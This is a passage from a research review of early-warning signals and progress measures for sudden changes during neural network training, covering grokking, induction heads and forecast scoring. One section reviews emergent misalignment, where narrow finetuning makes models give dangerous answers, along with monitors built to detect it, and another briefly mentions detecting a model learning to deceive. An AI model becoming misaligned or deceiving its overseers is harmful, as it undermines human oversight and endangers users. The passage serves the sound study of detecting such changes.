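A logit can therefore change because the hidden state h has changed, because the row w(v) has changed, or both.

In an invented example, a hidden state has two components, and the second records whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The state is (1, 0.8) after "The keys to the cabinet" and (1, −0.8) after "The key to the cabinet". If the output weights are (0.6, 0) for "is" and (0.5, 0) for "are", the model predicts "is" in both cases and is right only for the singular subject. A probe on the second component can already identify the subject's number correctly in both. If training then changes the weights to (0.6, −0.3) and (0.5, 0.3), the model predicts the right verb both times, even though its hidden states haven't changed.

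He and colleagues examined Pythia at 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, along with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They tested subject number in the two larger Pythia models, and compared probes on the hidden states with the model's own preference between a right and a wrong verb:

| Model and sentence type | Probe at start of training | Probe at step 512 | Model's own choice at step 512 | Model's own choice at step 2,000 |
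|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, varied nouns and verbs | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 1B, simple | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1B, varied nouns and verbs | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.93 |

At step 512, a probe could already find the information inside the models, though their choices were still at chance. The models' own accuracy had risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison, so the probe's lead may be only a few hundred steps out of 143,000. But when the models had to choose between "himself" and "herself", the probe and the output improved together.

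The readout reorganised most strongly between about steps 512 and 1,600 in all three Pythia models. In the smallest, the readout's rows came to separate categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals, over much the same period. But a slow readout can't fully explain the agreement results. He et al. took the hidden states from step 512 of the 6.9-billion-parameter model and decoded them with readouts from other intermediate checkpoints, including later ones. Even the best of these readouts performed at chance, so the hidden states also had to change before a readout could decode them correctly.

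For general text prediction, a later readout did help. Combining the hidden states from step 256 of the 1-billion-parameter model with the readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.5. But nearly 98% of that test text was in languages other than English, and on English the best swap lowered the loss by only about 0.05. Pythia's training data was mostly English, so by this measure the readout lagged only slightly behind the hidden states on the model's main language.

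He and colleagues also trained models of 31 million parameters that differed in how fast the readout learned, and used a different test, predicting how common the next token would be. With the readout's learning rate at the normal value or four times higher, the gap between probe and output closed by step 1,024. At a quarter of the normal rate, it took until step 2,048. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. The size of the effect in larger models is uncertain, because there was only one run per setting and the readout holds 42% of the weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. The runs do show that a developer can change when an ability becomes visible without much changing the final loss.

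He and colleagues note that the induction heads formed at nearly the same stage of training. The heads' attention patterns don't pass through the readout, so a slow readout would not make their formation look sudden. It could still affect when the jump in in-context learning appears to happen, because Olsson and colleagues calculated that jump from the loss.

The main problem with using probes as progress measures is that the gap between what a probe can read and what the model can do sometimes never closes. At the end of training, a probe could tell with near-perfect accuracy which of two numbers in a prompt was smaller, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model chose the right one only 45% of the time. Anyone relying on the probe would have predicted an ability that the model never showed. The probe also scored 0.86 on this question before the model had any training, apparently because it could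 learn a value for each number from the token alone, so a high score need not reflect anything the model has learned. Naidu and colleagues guarded against this with their random-weights baseline.

Subject number avoids that second problem, since most of its probes started near chance, and its probes improved before the model's behavior did, as a precursor should. The causal evidence is indirect. Changing the speed of the readout altered when information reached the output, but no experiment altered when the hidden states acquired subject number. The checkpoints are too sparse to show much about smoothness. In some cases the model's accuracy never caught up with the probe's, which is a bad sign for using probes to predict behavior. In the 1-billion-parameter model, for example, a probe's accuracy on sentences such as "The author that admires the senators" rose from 0.56 to 1.00 by step 512,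 while the model's own accuracy was 0.55 at step 2,000 and had reached only 0.79 when training ended.

### Emergent misalignment

A model's behavior, like its skills, can change abruptly. A model finetuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, sometimes starts giving dangerous answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that the behavior appears during training.

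Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small adapter. In the smallest version, the adapter changes a layer along a single direction, so the change is easy to follow. In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported that this direction turned sharply, and the gradient norm spiked, at about the time misalignment appeared. If the gradient norm peaks well before the behaviour changes, as Arnold and Lörch found, the peak could serve as a warning.

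Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the internal transition in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. To measure turning, they compared the directions from the adapter's position at one step to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine between these directions is −1 if the adapter is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has doubled back.

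The model became misaligned, but the internal signals didn't match the change in its behaviour. The adapter's direction turned sharply at around step 200 of the first phase, which did not correspond to the rise in bad answers. When Rao and colleagues then trained on safe advice and on risky advice again, the direction wavered throughout, with no such turn at the later changes. The gradient norm had no clear peak apart from one near step 200 that they considered spurious. Both signals therefore fail the predictive test badly, though the evidence comes from one model, and the behavioural scores cited for comparison with the turn appear to come from runs with a larger adapter. A peak or a sharp turn is also hardly smoother than the behaviour itself.

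Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) had more success with a measure defined before finetuning, in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, they gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters contrasting instructions, such as to be safe or to ignore all safety limits. They used the average difference in activations as the direction for that trait. Every ten steps of finetuning, they measured how far the model had drifted along each direction. A statistical model fitted on earlier runs converted the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and a prediction above 6% triggered an alarm.

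On 36 runs with datasets not used for fitting, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, all five in runs that later turned dangerous. In another experiment, the researchers finetuned the models on safe and dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The safe answers also made the models drift, in one model 72% as much as the dangerous answers did, but the pattern across the seven traits still distinguished the two in most cases.

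Few measures have been tested so thoroughly on new runs, including runs that stayed safe, but this one gives almost no advance notice. In the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the misalignment in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in 4, with a median lead time of zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a way to decide which checkpoints to test that takes few resources. It passes the predictive test as a detector but fails the test of moving earlier than the behaviour. They didn't establish that it is smoother than the behaviour and don't claim to have identified the cause. It also needs recalibrating for new conditions. The same version of the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model until they refitted it.

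*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides some causal evidence for a related direction, which represents a harmful persona. Removing this direction throughout low-rank finetuning on code cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left them at 4.4%. The model still learned the coding task. But in a run that adjusted all the weights, pushing the activations away from the persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%. Training probably changed the weights to counteract the push, and those changes still had an effect after the push stopped.

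## Can a progress measure work without knowing the mechanism?

In small networks, a progress measure can sometimes work without knowledge of the mechanism. Several such measures change well before grokking, but most don't show which ability is forming, and few researchers have checked how often they give false alarms.

Restricted and excluded loss have two main drawbacks: they work only on networks that add using waves, and they depend on knowing the finished circuit. A general measure would avoid both. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, also argue that people have to find each circuit by hand, which becomes impractical in larger models and leaves room for subjective judgement. Studying components one at a time can also miss what they do together. Barak and colleagues had already used a simple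 general measure on sparse parity, the largest distance that any weight has moved.

### Information shared among neurons

Neurons are redundant when they carry the same information. They are synergistic when they jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. Clauw and colleagues compare the two with a quantity called O-information. For a group Z of n neurons, it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)],

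where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Redundancy dominates when Ω is positive and synergy when it is negative.

If three neurons are always all on or all off, with equal probability, the group has one bit of entropy. So does each neuron and each pair, so Ω is 1. In a second case, two neurons behave like independent coin tosses, and the third is on only when exactly one of them is on. Any two neurons' states then determine the third's, but one neuron's state alone doesn't help predict another's. The group and each pair have two bits of entropy and each neuron has one, so Ω is 2 + 3 × (1 − 2), or −1.

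Clauw and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 250 hidden neurons to add modulo 97. Since 250 neurons have too many subsets to check, they grouped neurons with similar activity into ten clusters. They then searched all of the about one thousand combinations of clusters for the most synergistic and the most redundant. Each extra cluster would double the search, so the method is hard to scale, and clustering may lose some of the structure the method is supposed to measure.

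They interpret rising synergy as a sign that neurons are combining features into a general solution. With weak weight decay, synergy rose early, fell back and then rose again before the network generalised. It fell again as test accuracy climbed, perhaps because the network was dropping connections it no longer needed. Synergy can therefore fall during either a setback or success, but redundancy helps to tell them apart because it fell during the setback and rose during the success.

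The evidence that an early peak in synergy predicts grokking is thin. Networks trained with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had this peak and grokked, while those with 10 or 50 had lower synergy and did not. Weight decay that strong could suppress almost any kind of structure, so this comparison doesn't show that synergy is especially informative. Clauw and colleagues ask for more models and statistical tests. They also trained the most synergistic neurons alone, with the others set to zero. At a weight decay of 2, this smaller network grokked sooner than the full one, but it did not differ much from a network made of the remaining neurons.

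### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, written λ, describes how freely a network's weights can vary without making its loss noticeably worse. Consider all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the current loss, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases, so that the logarithm drops out. The coefficient is the rate at which the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

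With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the acceptable settings form a disc whose area is proportional to the tolerance ε, so λ is 1. Making the tolerance a hundred times tighter makes the area a hundred times smaller. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second weight can take any value, λ is 1/2, and the same tightening makes the area only ten times smaller. In simple sums like these, a weight adds 1/2 to λ if the loss rises with its square, 1/4 if it rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the weight has no effect. λ is therefore something like a count of the weights the network is using, and a rise means the network has become more complex. It doesn't measure steepness, because multiplying the loss by ten changes c but not λ.

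Nobody can compute this volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ by taking random walks near the network's current weights, with a pull towards low loss and another towards the starting point. The estimate is proportional to the average loss along these walks minus the loss at the start. If many directions leave the loss unchanged, the walks stay at low loss and the estimate is small.

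For a language model with only about 3 million parameters, estimating λ at every checkpoint took around 200 hours on one GPU. Using fewer walks per checkpoint cut later runs to about two hours on a TPU. The walks also need careful tuning, because bad settings can make the estimates diverge. In theory, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in training usually isn't at one, but Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by pulling each walk strongly enough towards its starting point.

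They divided training into stages at the points where the curve of λ briefly levelled off, and then looked for changes in the model during each stage. For the language model, which had two layers of attention heads and nothing else, they found:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens, and the use of position |
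| 6,500–8,500 | the start of the previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | induction heads and in-context learning |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to read from and write to the same parts of the model's activations. This happened before any measurable change in their attention patterns, so it may be an earlier precursor than the attention scores other researchers have tracked, but researchers still needed the finished model to identify those heads.

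The direction of the curve is harder to interpret. During the third stage λ fell even though the model was building part of a new circuit, and Hoogland and colleagues could not explain why. They also trained a small transformer to infer a linear function from examples in its context. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its λ fell sharply while its predictions on typical inputs kept improving. But its in-context learning got worse on unusually large inputs, which a developer who watched only the loss on typical inputs would have missed. Many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero over the same period, which may partly explain the fall in λ.

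The match between stages and abilities is good evidence that λ responds to real changes, and similar stages appeared with other seeds. But the evidence is correlational, as Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge. They also found the boundaries by smoothing the curve from a completed run, and confirming that a curve has levelled off requires later checkpoints. Their method is therefore better suited to dividing a training run into stages afterwards than to warning of changes during it.

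### Curvature and losses that move together

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measures whether the order of training steps matters. The network takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B, then returns to its starting weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the lengths of the separate steps on A and B. If the loss has the same slope everywhere, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero.

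Suppose a network has one weight, currently at 0. Batch A pulls it towards 1, batch B pulls it towards 3, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. Training on A then B moves the weight to 0.1 and then 0.39. Training on B then A moves it to 0.3 and then 0.37. The defect is the difference between the end points, 0.02, divided by the product of the lengths of the separate steps, 0.1 × 0.3, which gives about 0.67.

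If the batches instead pull towards 0.1 and 0.3, the curvature is the same but the defect is 6.7. The defect can therefore rise because of smaller gradients as well as greater curvature. Gradients often shrink once a network has fitted its training set, so a high defect is not clear evidence that the loss landscape has become more curved.

Each measurement needs four gradient calculations. Xu took the median of five measurements every 100 to 500 steps, which adds 4% to 20% to the number of gradient calculations in training. The alarm went off when the median exceeded both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

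Xu tested the alarm on two tasks unlike modular arithmetic. In SCAN, a transformer translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other task, based on Dyck languages, it outputs the nesting depth of each bracket in a sequence. The alarm came before grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 Dyck runs that did. Only one run on each task failed to grok, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

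Slower runs had proportionally longer lead times. For SCAN, Xu fitted

lead time = 0.149 × (grokking step)^1.18.

The formula gives a lead of about 970 steps for a run that groks at step 1,700. For the slowest run, which grokked at around step 115,000, it gives about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before training began, so the formula is at best a rough summary. At slow learning rates, the alarm came in the first 3% to 10% of the time to grokking. That is plenty of notice, but without a reliable formula it gives little idea of when grokking will happen.

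Interventions provide some causal evidence. When Xu amplified the effect that the defect measures, grokking was about 32% faster on SCAN and 50% faster on the bracket task, but amplification had no effect in modular arithmetic. Suppressing the parts of the gradient that pointed away from the main path of the weights delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. However, this suppression restricts how the weights can change, so it could slow learning for reasons unrelated to the defect.

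Another approach looks for examples whose losses begin to change together. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer record the loss on each of a set of test examples, called a probe set, over a sliding window of training steps. They then calculate how strongly each pair of losses varies together. The eigenvalues of the resulting table measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. The warning signal is the variance of these eigenvalues, called the spectral heat capacity. The participation ratio measures how many directions share the variation.

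If the losses on four examples vary independently and equally, the eigenvalues might all be 1, giving a spectral heat capacity of 0 and a participation ratio of 4. If the losses start to vary together, the eigenvalues might become 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, giving a heat capacity of 2.43 and a participation ratio of about 1.2. The method takes little compute, since it requires only the model's losses on the probe set and a small calculation.

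The post *early warning signals for capabilities during training* argues that a new ability affects many examples at once, so training may start to move along a direction that links their losses before it has gone far enough for the ability to work. In what physicists call a second-order transition, the landscape around the current state flattens gradually, so fluctuations grow and the system takes longer to settle. Hennick and Corlouer prove that their signal gives early warning in this case. The post explains that a first-order transition might give no warning, because the system jumps between two stable states and neither has to flatten beforehand, although a signal may still pick up the first traces of the new state.

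According to the post, the signal worked without tuning in simple linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads and emergent misalignment. However, the experimenters already knew where each transition was and compared the signal with it afterwards. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), whose own label-free probe failed a confirmation test, notes that Hennick and Corlouer report neither lead times nor a false-alarm rate. A reader of the post also objected that one eigenvalue should come to dominate even when a model learns a skill gradually. If so, the signal would detect learning in general, not only an approaching jump.

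Progress measures can also use activations instead of losses. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a network's activations spread over their possible directions. It falls as the activations concentrate in fewer directions. In the paper's experiments, each reading took about 8 milliseconds, and all the readings together took less than 0.05% of training time. But spectral entropy can also collapse without generalisation, as it did in networks without attention, so a fall alone doesn't show that grokking will follow.

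Whether a spectral signal appears before or after the sudden change can also depend on the task. Xu tracked how much of the weights' movement lay along a single direction. This share began to fall before grokking on modular arithmetic and the bracket task, but after grokking on SCAN.

### Class separation in hidden layers

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measures how well a network's last hidden layer sorts unseen examples by their answers. In modular multiplication, 2 × 3 and 1 × 6 belong to the same class because both equal 6. The measure is

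ILDR = average squared distance between class centres ÷ average squared distance of examples from their own centre.

If the class centres are 2 units apart and examples lie 4 units from their own centre, the ratio of the squared distances is 4/16, or 0.25. If both distances become 3, the ratio rises to 1. The alarm goes off when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Each reading uses at most 1,500 examples and doesn't require computing eigenvalues or extra gradients.

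Across eight seeds of multiplication modulo 97, the networks grokked between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the class-separation alarm came 500 to 1,300 steps earlier, 950 on average. An alarm based on falling weight size was late in all eight. The class-separation alarm came 2,900 steps before grokking for division and 14,800 steps out of 20,200 before it for combining permutations of five objects, though each of these figures comes from a single run. The weight-size alarm also came early on the permutation task, by 12,600 steps, so it isn't always a lagging signal.

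All eight seeds grokked, so the false alarm rate can't be estimated from them. Golwala also dates grokking from the point at which accuracy on unseen examples passes 95%, so accuracy may already be rising during part of the alarm's lead time. In another test, Golwala sped up or delayed grokking by changing the learning rate or weight decay when the alarm went off. This is weak evidence that class separation causes generalisation, because those settings affect grokking whatever the alarm measures.

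The measure doesn't require a known circuit, but it requires unseen examples with correct answers. Anyone who has those examples already knows which ability to look for. They could also refit the network's output layer, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did, to test directly whether the hidden layer contains enough information to generalise.

### How often are the alarms right?

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, report false alarms and lead times together. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and recorded the probability each model assigned to the right answer on 100 fixed training examples. They then fitted a linear rule for how the distribution of these probabilities changed over short windows of training. The residual, the part the rule can't reproduce, is small when the outputs change steadily and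 large when they are reorganising.

They tested the alarm on new seeds, with 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not. The threshold is a multiple of each run's own baseline:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught in advance | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| above 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
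| above 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

Wang and colleagues fixed the middle rule in advance. Only four of its ten alarms preceded grokking, and its median lead is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another group of seeds, used earlier in the project, the same rule raised almost no alarms and detected none of the grokking runs.

The residual did better when used to rank runs. In a random pair of one grokking and one non-grokking run from the new seeds, the grokking run has the higher alarm score about 93% of the time. On a different pool of 22 runs, the total size of the weights separated the two groups 98% of the time, while the highest residual in each run did so only 41% of the time, worse than chance. The runs differed in weight decay, which directly controls the size of the weights, so this baseline may have just reflected the training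 settings. When Wang and colleagues matched the two signals for false alarms on the earlier seeds, the residual caught three-quarters of the grokking runs with a median lead of about 270 steps, while weight size raised no alarms.

A long lead time can also be a product of the alarm rule. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tested measures that need no labels on 15 networks that grokked and on 5 trained with random labels. The latter are blocked runs, built so that the network can't generalise, which makes any alarm in them false. An alarm went off when a measure rose far enough above its average over a baseline window at the start of training:

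| Measure | Baseline window (steps) | Early alarms | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of weights in few frequencies | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Gradient norm | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |

The frequency measure's alarm went off almost as soon as the baseline window ended, even in the blocked runs, where the network could not generalise. Lengthening the window by 5,000 steps therefore shortened the lead by 5,000 steps. Without the blocked runs, the measure would have looked excellent, with an early alarm every time and a lead of up to 10,000 steps. Several measures of how many directions the weights use changed too late, typically thousands of steps after grokking.

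Of the 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold, only the gradient norm with a 5,000-step window gave an early signal in every grokking run and no false alarms. After so many attempts, one success could easily be luck, and *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* treats it as exploratory. Five blocked runs are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because even with a true rate of 30%, about 17% of such sets of five would have no false alarms.

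### Comparing 53 measures

It is hard to tell which progress measures work best because most researchers test their own measure on their own networks. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* (ICML 2026) compares 53 measures based on weights, internal representations or outputs. It fits a hidden Markov model to each measure's values over time to see how well the measure recovers the phases of training.

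A hidden Markov model assumes that the network is always in one of a few phases that we can't observe directly. Each phase has a typical range of values for the measure, and a probability of changing to each other phase at the next checkpoint. An algorithm finds the ranges and probabilities that best fit the recorded values, then assigns each checkpoint to a phase. For example, if the values were 4.5, 4.4, 4.5, 2.1, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.1, the model would probably find three phases, with changes after the third and fifth checkpoints.

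Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, introduced this approach to compare training runs. They used 14 simple statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, and fitted one model to many seeds at once. The result is a map of the routes that runs take through training. In 40 runs of the modular addition task that Nanda and colleagues studied, the quickest runs went directly from the first phase to the last, while slower runs passed through one or two others. The quickest runs had a moderate drop in the size of the weights as they left the first phase, while slower runs had a larger or smaller drop. On a standard image task, all 40 runs took the same route.

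Hu and colleagues call a phase a detour if some runs skip it and the runs that spend longer in it take longer to finish. Changes to training could create or remove detours. Removing two stabilising components from an image network made its runs vary, while adding stabilising layers to the grokking networks greatly shortened the delay before they generalised. The map therefore helps explain why runs differ, but Hu and colleagues say they were not forecasting when a run would finish.

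The 53-measure comparison uses two tasks. One is ordinary modular addition. The other is a multilingual version, in which changing the share of data in each language controls how closely the transitions follow one another. When the transitions overlapped, every one of the 53 measures recovered the phases less well. So did a hidden Markov model fitted directly to validation accuracy, the accuracy on examples kept out of training. Three measures were most consistently among the best:

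- prediction entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many answers;
- PCA effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the network's activations vary;
- the local learning coefficient.

The failure with validation accuracy makes the general decline hard to interpret. Accuracy directly reflects what the network can do, so the hidden Markov model may be at fault as well as the measures. The model assigns the network to one phase at a time, but three languages with three possible phases each give 27 combinations, and a single number may take similar values in many of them. A method that represented several simultaneous changes might recover more information from the same measures.

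Still, the overlapping case is more realistic, because a language model learns many things in close succession. Good results on modular addition alone are therefore a poor guide to how a measure will perform in pretraining. Also, the comparison tests how well a measure recovers the phases of training, which is a different task from predicting a phase before it begins.

### Detecting a change without identifying it

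*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes general measures that reveal hidden progress on several tasks, including sparse parity and modular addition, for which other researchers had built specific measures. It concedes that the specific measures have a clearer meaning. A rise in excluded loss points to the clock circuit, whereas a rise in the local learning coefficient could reflect a new skill, more memorised text or a change in format.

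In a language model, a single number combines the effects of many changes, so one important change may barely move it. This matters little in a network that learns only modular addition, which has only one ability to track. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to stand out in the coefficient for a whole model. They point to later work that calculates it for one part of a model or one kind of text, which narrows down what is changing. Comparing coefficients between models of different sizes raises further problems.

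A measure based on a probe set can't detect a change in behaviour if the examples don't bring it out, as *early warning signals for capabilities during training* points out. Arithmetic questions may give no sign that a model is learning to deceive, and researchers need some idea of what deception will look like to choose examples that would reveal it. The same method can partly help if the probe set is broad enough, because it identifies which examples' losses are moving together. If those examples all involve nested brackets, a researcher can start by investigating how the model handles them.

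Researchers can also use general and specific measures in sequence. Wang and colleagues suggest using their residual to choose which parts of training to study more closely for the mechanism. Mistakes matter less in that role. With their middle rule, researchers would have examined ten runs to find four that were about to grok, which may be acceptable for choosing where to look but would be a poor basis for halting a training run. Wang and colleagues also tried automatically halving the learning rate at each alarm, but the networks did not reliably grok sooner, and one run in ten failed.

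## Can a precursor tell when an ability will appear?

In small transformers, a precursor can forecast when the ability to continue repeated text will appear. The models continue repeated text using induction heads, and the precursor is the previous-token head that supplies those heads with information. Tests on new runs measured the forecast error, and the study behind this result also documents several ways such forecasts fail.

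A claim that a measure "predicts" an ability can mean that the measure rises before the ability appears, that the ability appears sooner in runs where the measure rises sooner, or that the measure gives an estimate, with a known error, of when the ability will appear. A measure can rise early in every run without showing which runs will gain the ability first. Even if it does show this, it may not predict the timing precisely enough to be useful.

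Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, illustrates that a measure can rise before an ability appears without being a useful forecast of it. Sivasankar trained 180 small transformers on modular multiplication and similar tasks, and measured how many neurons in one layer shared the same strongest frequency, or its equivalent in the other tasks. Of the 178 runs that both crossed the measure's threshold and grokked, 152 crossed the threshold first. But training accuracy, which would not be treated as a forecast of grokking, reached 99% before grokking in every run that grokked, and its average lead was longer.

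The measure also poorly predicted the order in which runs grokked. The rank correlation between the timing of its rise and the timing of grokking was 0.18, where 1 means the same order and about 0 means the orders are unrelated. In multiplication modulo 97, the standard deviation across seeds was 549 steps for the grokking step and 1,110 steps for the gap between the measure's rise and grokking. Adding the average gap to the step of the rise would therefore have predicted grokking less accurately than always predicting the average grokking step. The same holds in seven of the other eight tasks. Sivasankar has withdrawn claims in an earlier version that this kind of signal was a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor.

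Even alarms that rank events in the right order may not predict when each event will happen. If alarms at steps 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 precede events at steps 2,000, 5,000 and 20,000, the rank correlation is 1, but a forecaster could not work out from the alarms alone how long to wait. Xu's formula for grokking on SCAN has a related problem, because it calculates the lead time from the grokking step, which a forecaster doesn't know when the alarm goes off. Taken at face value, the formula matches an alarm at step 2,000 to grokking at about step 8,000 or about step 24,000, and the forecaster would need other information, such as the learning rate, to choose between them.

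Golwala's class-separation alarm does better on this test. It came an average of 950 steps before grokking, and adding 950 steps to each alarm would have predicted the grokking step to within 450 steps in the eight runs. The grokking steps in those runs covered a range of 1,700. The error could be larger on new runs because the average was calculated from the same eight.

### How to score a forecast

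In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe argues that researchers should score early warnings as strictly as forecasts, starting with a fixed definition of the event. Howe first dated an ability to when a run reached half of its own highest score, but a single late outlier could move that date. Howe then switched to an absolute score, which the model had to reach at two evaluations in a row in the main experiment.

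A lead time also means little without a false-alarm rate. It is easy to mistake a run that ended too soon for one in which the ability would never appear. Wang and colleagues stopped their runs at 6,000 steps, so some false alarms may have come from networks that would have grokked later. Blocked runs avoid this ambiguity.

A forecast of when an ability will appear should include an interval. Researchers can test the interval by measuring its coverage, the share of new runs in which the ability appears within it. For a 90% interval, coverage should be about 90%. Width matters too, because an interval as long as the whole training run would always contain the event.

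Howe says that earlier researchers offered warning signs but never scored them as forecasts. This is slightly too strong, because Wang and colleagues had reported both lead times and false alarms two months earlier, although they did not forecast dates.

### Forecasts from early training and from the settings

Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, tried to predict early in training whether a network would grok, so that researchers could stop runs that wouldn't. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps by filtering out the slow trend and calculating the energy of what remained. The settings with strong early oscillations roughly matched those in which the network had generalised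 by step 10,000.

This resemblance between two charts is suggestive, but there is no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate. Learning rate and weight decay could also explain the resemblance, since they affect both the oscillations and the chance of generalising. Notsawo and colleagues counted any generalisation as grokking, whether or not it came late, so their signal doesn't distinguish a long delay from a short one.

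They used a separate forecast, based on the fraction r of examples in the training set, to decide when to give up on a run. They fitted the step at which a run generalises as a × r^(−γ) + b, where a, b and γ are constants, and stopped any run that hadn't generalised within 1,000 steps of the predicted step.

Aoyama and colleagues used training settings in a similar way to predict when induction heads form in language models. Their formula is

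number of updates = e^13.26 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of passages in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each passage. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the passage length reduces it by about 35%. They fitted the formula to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and found that model size made no measurable difference. When they repeatedly fitted it to 28 of the models and predicted the other seven, it usually explained 80% to 90% of the variation.

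The formula's errors can still be large for an individual model. With Pythia's batch and passage sizes, it predicts that induction starts at about 0.8 billion training tokens. Howe found almost no induction in Pythia at 1.07 billion tokens, and strong induction at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion.

The formula also predicts the same date for every seed. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, because Aoyama and colleagues found only small differences between three seeds in each of six settings. But a developer still has to look at a particular run to know whether it is ahead or behind.

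They also studied what determines whether induction heads form at all. They varied how often tokens recurred within a passage and how reliably the same token followed each time. When recurrences made up 10% of positions, the heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less. Experimenters can therefore block induction heads by changing only the training text.

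### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language. Each token depended only on the one before it, except where an earlier stretch of text was repeated. The distance between repeats varied, so the models could not rely on copying from a fixed number of positions back. Another 15 runs were set up to block induction. Ten used the same language without repeats, and five used single-layer models, which have too few layers for the usual induction circuit.

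Howe counted the ability as present once repetition lowered the model's loss on random sequences by 2, which makes the right token about seven times as probable. The alarm went off when a first-layer head scored at least 0.10 for attention to the previous token.

The models gained the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median lead of 975 steps. The order in which the alarms went off matched the order in which the models gained the ability almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.977. The alarm did not go off in any blocked run.

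A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, also with a correlation of 0.977. Howe chose this threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance, but the loss crossed it a median of only 50 steps before the event, and in at least one run after it, so the threshold was detecting the change as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone, and counts the tie as a failed prediction. Small early improvements in copying did not predict the timing (correlation −0.03), so in these runs the internal signal contained information about timing that the model's early behaviour did not.

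Howe turned the alarm into a forecast by predicting that the event would come 975 steps after it, and used 15 of the seeds to measure how far off that prediction was. The resulting 90% intervals had a median width of 300 steps and contained the event in all 15 of the other runs. Without the alarm, a forecaster who knew only the results of earlier seeds would have had to allow for a range of 1,750 steps, about six times as wide.

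Fifteen successes out of 15 are encouraging but leave some uncertainty about the coverage. If the true coverage were 82%, 15 out of 15 would still occur about one time in 20.

### Tests on new settings

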